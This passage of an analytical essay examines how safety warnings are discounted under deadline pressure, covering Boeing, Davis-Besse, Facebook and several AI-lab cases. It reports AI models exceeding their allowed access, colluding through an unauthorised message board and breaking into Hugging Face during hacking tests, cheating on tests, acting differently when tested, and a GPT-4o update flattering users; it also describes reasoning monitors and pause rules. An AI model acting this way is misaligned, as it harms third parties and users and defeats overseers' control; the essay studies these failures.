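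Managers on the 737 programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA managers had a similar screen saver that counted down to a space station deadline. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with stock options for keeping to the schedule. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, told the head of the programme that the military would halt production if it had safety problems like the ones he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the programme's head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing did not slow the line until April 2019. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems contributed to either crash.

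The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Still, much of the evidence about training comes from Boeing's own emails and meeting minutes. Boeing also reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

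It is harder to say how many people at Boeing saw a danger and played it down. Many seem to have sincerely believed that pilots would react quickly. FAA guidance, which allowed four seconds, was based on the same assumption, and the slow response in 2012 came from one pilot in one test. The natural check would have been to surprise more pilots in a simulator. But if an engineer had shown that pilots needed practice, Boeing would have owed Southwest a great deal of money.

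### The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA doesn't check every part of a new aircraft itself. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, presumably because they know the design better than any official could. These employees give the regulator information that doesn't depend on the managers responsible for the schedule. But a manufacturer such as Boeing also pays them, and their colleagues have deadlines to meet.

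The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which representatives had important information and apparently did not pass it on to the FAA. One representative agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. At least four knew about the 10-second response. Another raised concerns about MCAS in 2016, but only inside Boeing. Not all of this broke FAA rules, which makes the arrangement look worse, because a representative could follow them and still leave the FAA uninformed.

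The remaining case concerned a compliance constraint. In August 2017, a few months after the MAX entered service, Boeing complained to a supplier that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the fleet. The alert should have told pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, but it worked only with an optional display that more than 80% of the aircraft lacked. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety. But because it was part of the approved design, every aircraft Boeing delivered needed a working one. Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, with the launch of a later model, and a representative consented. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. It had drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it.

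In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who did this delegated work, and more than 520 took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", four-fifths of them more than once. The causes they described included heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of being both the regulator's representative and Boeing's expert. The survey also found that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported such pressure.

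When Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That reflects well on the training, but employees who know how to report pressure can still be afraid to do it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe, and it didn't compare Boeing with other manufacturers.

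The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, presents the results of an outside review that Congress ordered after the crashes. The panel based its 27 findings and 53 recommendations on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It saw a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some interviewees, including people who did the FAA's delegated work, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

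Boeing had reorganised the unit by then, which the panel thought gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But it warned that they could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs. The panel did not say how often this happened. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

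### Davis-Besse and the negotiated deadline

Sometimes a regulator sets the first date and the company tries to move it. In the spring of 2001, operators of the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found large cracks around some of the tubes passing through the lid of a reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, the reactor would start losing its cooling water. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting them required shutting the reactor down.

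FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep the plant running until its planned refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. It told the regulator that shutting down earlier could be costly and might cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, found that NRC staff judged in September 2001 that the plant failed four of the agency's five safety principles. By late November they had drafted an order to shut it down. They then asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to persuade them not to issue the order. The next day the company offered to shut the plant down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if needed. The NRC recorded that the company also promised to keep backup safety systems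 as available as possible. The agency accepted within days.

When FirstEnergy opened up the reactor, it found three cracked tubes, about as the NRC's staff had predicted. In March it also found that boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel lid. Nobody had predicted this damage, which NRC inspectors put at about 30 square inches. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The lining had not been designed to hold pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

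NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak before they could order Davis-Besse to shut down for leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But only an inspection could prove it, and an inspection required a shutdown, which GAO called a "Catch-22". The burden of proof had shifted to the people who wanted to stop, as it had at the Challenger teleconference.

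FirstEnergy had a detailed refuelling schedule when it negotiated the delay with NRC staff. The agency's inspector general concluded that staff allowed the delay in large part because they wanted to save the company money. He also found that the original deadline had no scientific basis. Staff had chosen 31 December because it gave plants five months to plan, and they struggled to explain why it was any safer than 1 January.

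In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected most of this on behalf of the commissioners. He pointed out that the NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date, that its experts unanimously saw no significant safety concern in waiting until February, and that they had been right about the cracks. He called blaming them for corrosion they did not know about "Monday-morning quarterbacking", but accepted that they should have documented their reasons sooner.

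Meserve has a point about hindsight. The corrosion had probably been going on for years, and the extension added only 47 days. Even at four inches a year, the highest rate in an earlier industry study, the acid would have removed about half an inch of steel in that time. But his defence is weaker on what the NRC knew in November. GAO's consultants thought the NRC had underestimated the risk of an accident, and even the agency's own estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

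Less well-known deadlines probably did more damage. During earlier shutdowns, workers had left some of the boric acid on the reactor lid because the restart schedule limited their cleaning time. For over a decade, FirstEnergy also postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. Together, these decisions kept anyone from seeing the hole.

### Facebook and the promises its engineers could not check

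With compliance, a company may have made the promise to a regulator, and the problem may lie deep in how it built its systems. European data protection law requires companies to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. In 2021 privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business wrote an internal memo about whether its systems could apply limits like these. The news site Motherboard published the memo in 2022.

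The engineers wrote that they lacked enough control over how the systems used data to make the commitments regulators expected, such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". The engineers compared the data to ink poured into a lake that nobody could gather up again. Getting control would take years of investment.

A launch review could do little about a problem like this. Suppose a lawyer asks, two weeks before a new advertising product comes out, whether it uses phone numbers that people supplied only for security. If the engineers can't trace the numbers, they can't answer, even with another month. The company can cancel the product, rebuild the systems underneath it, or release it without an answer. By that stage, releasing it costs much less than the other two options.

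Facebook replied that the memo did not describe its extensive privacy controls and should not be read as proof that the company broke the law. That seems fair up to a point, since the memo shows engineers warning that the company could not be sure of keeping certain promises, not that it broke them. The memo also concerns systems already running, so it is only indirect evidence about release dates.

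### GPT-4o and the party before the tests

GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

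The tests took one week. Sources in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) put the time at nine days, which may just be a different way of counting. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". He also said the team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future.

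The preparedness team had anticipated the problem. In April its representative agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

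The fallback plan was a good idea because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its date, which makes a warning easier to accept. OpenAI also held back some features. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that OpenAI was delaying the voice function until the autumn because of safety tests. But a fallback helps only if testers find the problem and reviewers understand it, and the schedule left little time for either.

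Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and they complained that the company had treated the process as an afterthought. None of this shows that the model was dangerous. A launch party also proves little by itself, since companies have to book rooms in advance. The party would have mattered less if the invitation had included a deadline for the advisory group to say no to the release.

### A safety report that arrived after the model

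Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that by 9 April Google still had not published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and limitations. Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for all major new public models more powerful than existing ones, and it had made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

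Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a short model card in mid-April. For about three weeks before that, nobody outside the company could check what it had tested or found, though the missing card did not prove that Google had skipped testing. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research system weeks before publishing the report on it.

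The delay was short, but it shows that Google's launch date was firmer than its promise to publish the report, which staff could finish after the launch. If a company wants such a promise to act as a compliance constraint, someone needs the authority to hold back the model until the report is ready.

### How long do testers have in 2026?

At least some outside evaluators seem to be getting far less time to test new models before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some had days instead of weeks. In the simple model above, cutting a test from three weeks to three days would lower the chance of finding a serious defect from 78% to 19%.

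The length of a testing period may also overstate how much testing takes place. Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they quickly reach the limit and can't run large tests. Harder tests also cost more. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a test in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that buying information about a single such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models have also begun to recognise when someone is testing them, so testers need more time to work out how far they can trust a good result.

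Axios gives no average, and testers who feel rushed are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. A day of testing may also achieve more than it did in 2024, because evaluators can automate much of the work. Developers' own staff usually have a model for longer than outsiders do. OpenAI also delayed its Astra model for several weeks in 2026 to strengthen protections.

Some evaluators want to test models during training instead of just before the public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during safety testing. Earlier testing would also let testers report a problem before the company had promised anyone a date.

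For now, developers decide whether outside testers get access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributed the short testing windows and usage caps to this dependence. A tester who needs another week has to ask the company to delay its own launch.

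## What has happened to warnings inside AI companies?

Investigators could trace warnings through NASA and Boeing because they could demand emails and question the people who wrote them. Nobody has published an investigation like that into an AI company. The public record consists of the companies' own reports, sworn testimony from a lawsuit between rivals, and what unnamed employees have told reporters. Companies know the most about their own mistakes, but they choose what to publish. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but they answer only the questions lawyers ask. Unnamed employees may reveal what a company leaves out, but readers can't easily judge their motives or how much they saw.

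The three best-documented cases all happened at OpenAI, partly because it was the defendant in a long trial and has published detailed accounts of two of its own failures. A company without such public records would look better but might not be safer.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, required their joint Deployment Safety Board to review and approve new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, before OpenAI had released the model.

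According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI's board found out about the test when an employee told an independent director after a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended the meeting without mentioning the test.

If this is right, the warning failed because someone who could have told the directors kept quiet. Research on employee silence mostly concerns people lower down, but a chief executive also passes information up when he reports to his board. The news also came too late, because Microsoft had already gone ahead. Altman may have thought the test too minor to mention, or assumed that the directors knew. Windows Central gives no explanation from him or from either company, and its article summarizes another outlet's reporting, so the details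 deserve some caution.

The directors also heard too little about the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to sworn testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former director. A Reuters report in The Standard quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing it "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and is the mother of four of his children.

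Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI business, sued the company, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

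Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Windows Central describes a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman made the same claim about that model.

On Murati's account, a requirement to review the model had become permission to skip the review by the time it reached her. The change did no lasting damage because she asked the lawyer directly. Linda Ham failed to do this with the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing. But Murati was one of the most senior people in the company and already had doubts about Altman. A project manager who heard the same thing from the chief executive would probably have believed it, and might not have felt free to check.

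Murati also said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. When this happens, each person hears a consistent story, so they can discover the contradiction only if they compare what they were told.

OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Because the case was about OpenAI's conversion into a profit-making business, the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. Murati now runs her own AI company, which gives her a possible motive to criticise him, but she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify removing him.

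One of Musk's lawyers went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. This conflicts with Murati's sworn, first-hand testimony, and a lawyer's contention is not evidence. It seems most likely that the model was nearly released without a review but did receive one.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the court that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the lawyer's version was true, and he charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour. Still, there is a good argument for his view: directors who doubt their chief executive's word can make little use of even accurate reassurance. Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

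### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model whose original safety tests it had squeezed into a week. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly frank account of how the update got through review.

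| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Included no test for flattery |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
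| Hands-on testing by internal experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

The hands-on testers were experienced model designers whose job was to notice things that automated tests might miss. Staff had been discussing flattery as a risk for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during this testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' unease. It chose to launch because of the good results with users, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

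The people making the decision heard the testers' warning that something was "slightly off" and discounted it. The warning's vagueness probably made that easier. The testers had not identified what was wrong, and their impression was hard to weigh against a chart. Roger Boisjoly had a similar problem when he couldn't quantify his concern about Challenger's O-rings.

However, the favourable ratings were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained this update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. Excessive eagerness to please should therefore raise a model's score on that test.

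If users prefer being flattered, a good result in a user trial raises the chance that the model is too flattering, but OpenAI treated its trial as a reason to worry less. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the testers' unease meant a 10% chance that the model was too flattering, and that a flattering model has an 80% chance of doing well with users while a sound one has a 60% chance. A good result then raises the chance of a problem to about 13%.

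Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as a premature release and notes that OpenAI had not tested for flattery. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to build such a test, since extending the same user trial by a month would presumably have produced more good ratings.

OpenAI's decision had some justification, because most unease of this kind is probably a false alarm and the mistake was quick to reverse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and restored the old version within about two days. But this couldn't undo anything people had done on the model's advice in the meantime, and OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

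Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative judgements even when user trials looked good. It had previously used its tests of deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop releases. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

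These changes give the testers' judgement a formal place in the decision. However, OpenAI set no public standard for how many testers have to object, or how strongly, so a manager with a date to meet can still decide that the objections are too few or too weak.

### The warnings before July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, show that several people at the company had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) later reported an earlier warning that OpenAI had not mentioned.

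| When | Who knew what | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and emailed top executives | Executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time | Emails seen by The New York Times, and unnamed employees |
| Late May | An internal team saw an AI agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who later handled the incident | OpenAI |
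| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test and found that agents were using the message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Leaders responsible for incidents learned that agents had compromised an internal service | Staff made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July | OpenAI |
| 19 July | Security staff investigated another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day | OpenAI |

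The two emails reached people with the authority to act, who discounted them, reportedly because of the release date. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others. Reporters saw messages in which the employees set out their concerns. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees themselves, who were not authorised to speak publicly, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

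OpenAI's account supports the employees on the main point. The company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used the software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

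It appears that two people identified a real weakness, and that the reason executives gave for leaving it alone had nothing to do with whether the two were right. This doesn't mean the executives caused the break-in by refusing to move a date. The warning may have been a general worry about monitoring that didn't mention these particular tests. The deadline in the emails may also have concerned other models, since the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

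The loss of the late-May warning is harder to explain because OpenAI has not disclosed whom the team told, if anyone. The team may have kept the observation to itself, or reported it to someone who passed on a milder version or nothing at all. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

The team may also have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in AI research and says most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. Researchers who see models cheat every week could easily have taken this for one more example. If so, normalisation of deviance had begun before anyone had to make a decision.

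The on-call staff in June had better information, and they too let the test continue. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. Perhaps the alert looked like the expected result of a hacking test, since the models' task was to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff who discounted this warning were the closest to the facts, and were near the bottom of the organisation rather than at the top.

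By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents communicating with one another when they should have been working alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, neither the message board nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders knew that agents had gained control of an internal service, so they had it rebuilt, removed the passwords that agents had misused, and blocked the weaknesses that staff had found. This was a sensible response to a security fault in one piece of software, but it was not enough to stop models that cooperated to get around restrictions. The forbidden behaviour began again within about a day of the tests resuming.

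This looks like structural secrecy, as in the Columbia case. Researchers tend to notice odd behaviour in a model, while security staff look for intruders and compromised machines. OpenAI says what happened did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A report that fits neither category can easily be left with no one responsible for it.

The first break-in, on 11 July, came about six weeks after the late-May observation and two weeks after the June alert. The company learned of it roughly a week later. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

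These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were. OpenAI's staff presumably saw many other oddities that spring that turned out to be harmless, though the company hasn't published a count. But stopping a test is much cheaper than delaying a product that customers are waiting for. Suppose a two-day pause in June would have cost $200,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a break-in at another company does $20 million of harm. If a pause would have let staff find the problem, it was worthwhile once the chance of a serious problem exceeded 1%. With costs anything like these, to justify continuing the test, the on-call staff would have needed to be almost certain that the alert was harmless.

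OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its short public post than in its technical report. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for June, when staff knew about the message board and decided to continue.

No outsider has published a check on this part of the story. OpenAI commissioned an independent study from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which produced a 91-page report. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers what the models did, but not the warnings in May and June, the decision not to stop the test, or whatever led the leaders to restart testing without complete information.

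### Who can stop a test now

After the incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules about who must be told of a worrying sign and what they may do about it. The rules are to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around restrictions or unauthorised cooperation between agents, and to set a response for each level of severity. They should also establish which teams must take part, who may pause or end a test, and who may approve restarting it.

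The most specific of the new rules sets a time limit for responding to alerts. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during tests or trial-and-error training. For the most severe alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

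This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied in June, and brings OpenAI closer to the rule NASA usually followed before the Challenger teleconference.

To see the rule's downside, suppose OpenAI gets 100 severe alerts, 5 of which are real. Suppose also that responders can clear 80% of the false ones in half an hour and never clear a real one by mistake.

| | Pause unless shown to be false | Pause only if shown to be real |
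|---|---|---|
| Real dangers stopped, out of 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Needless pauses, out of 95 false alarms | 19 | 0 |

The second column shows the results if half an hour is enough to prove only two of the five dangers. The new rule then stops three more dangerous runs but also causes 19 needless pauses. It is worth having if letting one dangerous run continue does more harm than about six needless pauses, which is easily true when the possible harm is a break-in at another company.

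The rule would probably have stopped the test in June, if the monitors had been running and had rated the behaviour as severe. It is less clear that the rule would have helped in May, when people noticed the problem, because OpenAI has published no similar time limit for reports from employees. Its new protocol says only that staff will assess and escalate such reports appropriately.

Much also depends on how responders behave after repeated false alarms. Colleagues whose experiments they have interrupted will complain, and the word "conclusively" leaves room for judgement, so a tired engineer may be too quick to dismiss an alert as false. OpenAI could watch for this by checking a sample of the alerts that responders cleared.

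OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and it hopes eventually to have severe problems trigger an automatic shutdown. That would remove the social pressure against stopping a test, though somebody would still have to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. The company has not said which people or positions will have the power to restart a test, even though the decision to resume on 7 July did as much damage as the decision not to stop in June.

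### Constraints that did move a date

OpenAI was much more willing to accept delay in August 2026 than when the two employees sent their emails. It stopped trial-and-error training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned such run on hold afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that many research tasks involving Astra or hacking ability also had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. It also moved staff to safety and security, and acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

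A break-in at another company had become public, and the Alabama attorney general soon sent OpenAI a subpoena about it. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra might have crossed the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI maintained that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The disclosure and OpenAI's conclusion came within a few weeks of each other, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the measures.

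If the threshold was the main reason the warning was taken seriously, the case supports setting limits early, as Campos and colleagues propose. If the main reason was the break-in, the case shows only that companies take warnings seriously after someone has been harmed. The threshold is also about to change, because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach the framework's limits. The new version could be stricter, but a company that revises a limit just as its models reach it has an obvious incentive to raise it.

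On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is a better example, though a modest one, of caution before anything goes wrong. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

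In both companies, senior management made the decision that became public. These cases show that executives can move a release date when they are convinced, but neither shows a tester or compliance officer convincing them. Outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier warning from staff played a part.

### Staff and management in late 2026

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios published an article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises it. Researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether anyone could guarantee control over more powerful models. Some thought humans could keep control even if models' abilities rose sharply, while others wanted to pause the training of new models. The concerns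 were mostly about unreleased models, and a major worry was that models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

An engineer and a manager who disagree about a product can normally resolve it by running another test. This is harder if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, because a good result then supports the manager's view without refuting the engineer's. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly in September that models were getting better at telling when people were watching them.

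At Anthropic, growth may be adding to the strain. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, after leaving OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The founders could settle a disagreement in one room, but Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and a company of that size would need about five levels if every manager had ten subordinates. A spokesperson said that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

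Some evidence of the strain comes from employees who left. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns and joined protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. In the Musk trial, Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there. She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI.

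Unhappy employees are more likely to leave, protest or call a reporter, so this evidence doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree with them. The two sides also overlap. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI might destroy humanity within a decade. Amodei then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. President Trump called such proposals a "hoax" that would help China, and executives at both companies make a milder version of the same argument when they defend their investments.

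Executives at these companies almost certainly know what their researchers fear, since some executives have expressed similar fears. The general warning about how fast to go seems to have reached the top more or less intact. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should be enough to stop, and the people who want to stop don't set the release dates.

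## Do confidential reports and the right to stop work help?

An engineer who has failed to persuade her managers gains little from another meeting with them. Airlines and hospitals have tried two remedies that depend less on persuasion. A confidential reporting system lets her send a warning to someone who can't punish her. *Stop-work authority* lets front-line staff halt an activity without prior approval. In the earlier inequality, where people speak up if p × b > c, confidentiality mainly lowers c, the downside of speaking up. Stop-work authority raises p, the chance that the warning changes anything, because nobody else has to agree.

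### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

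The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. NASA employed researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

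Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, descends too low, notices and climbs back. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* set out what happens if she reports it:

1. She describes the event on a form. A strip at the top holds her name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. They are pilots, mechanics and retired controllers, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.
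3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
4. Analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may telephone the pilot to clarify what she wrote.
5. NASA deletes anything that could identify her or anyone else, returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy.
6. NASA adds the edited version to a public database and destroys the original.

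An anonymous report would protect the pilot at least as well as a confidential one, but nobody could telephone her to ask questions. That is a good reason to make reports confidential instead.

The FAA promises not to use a pilot's report to NASA about her own mistake against her. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as a controller, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions. The mistake must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have sent the report within ten days. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the name.

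The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report. A pilot who suspects that a controller saw her mistake can protect herself from a suspension by filling in a form. The database therefore probably contains more than its share of mistakes that other people, rather than only the pilot, might have noticed.

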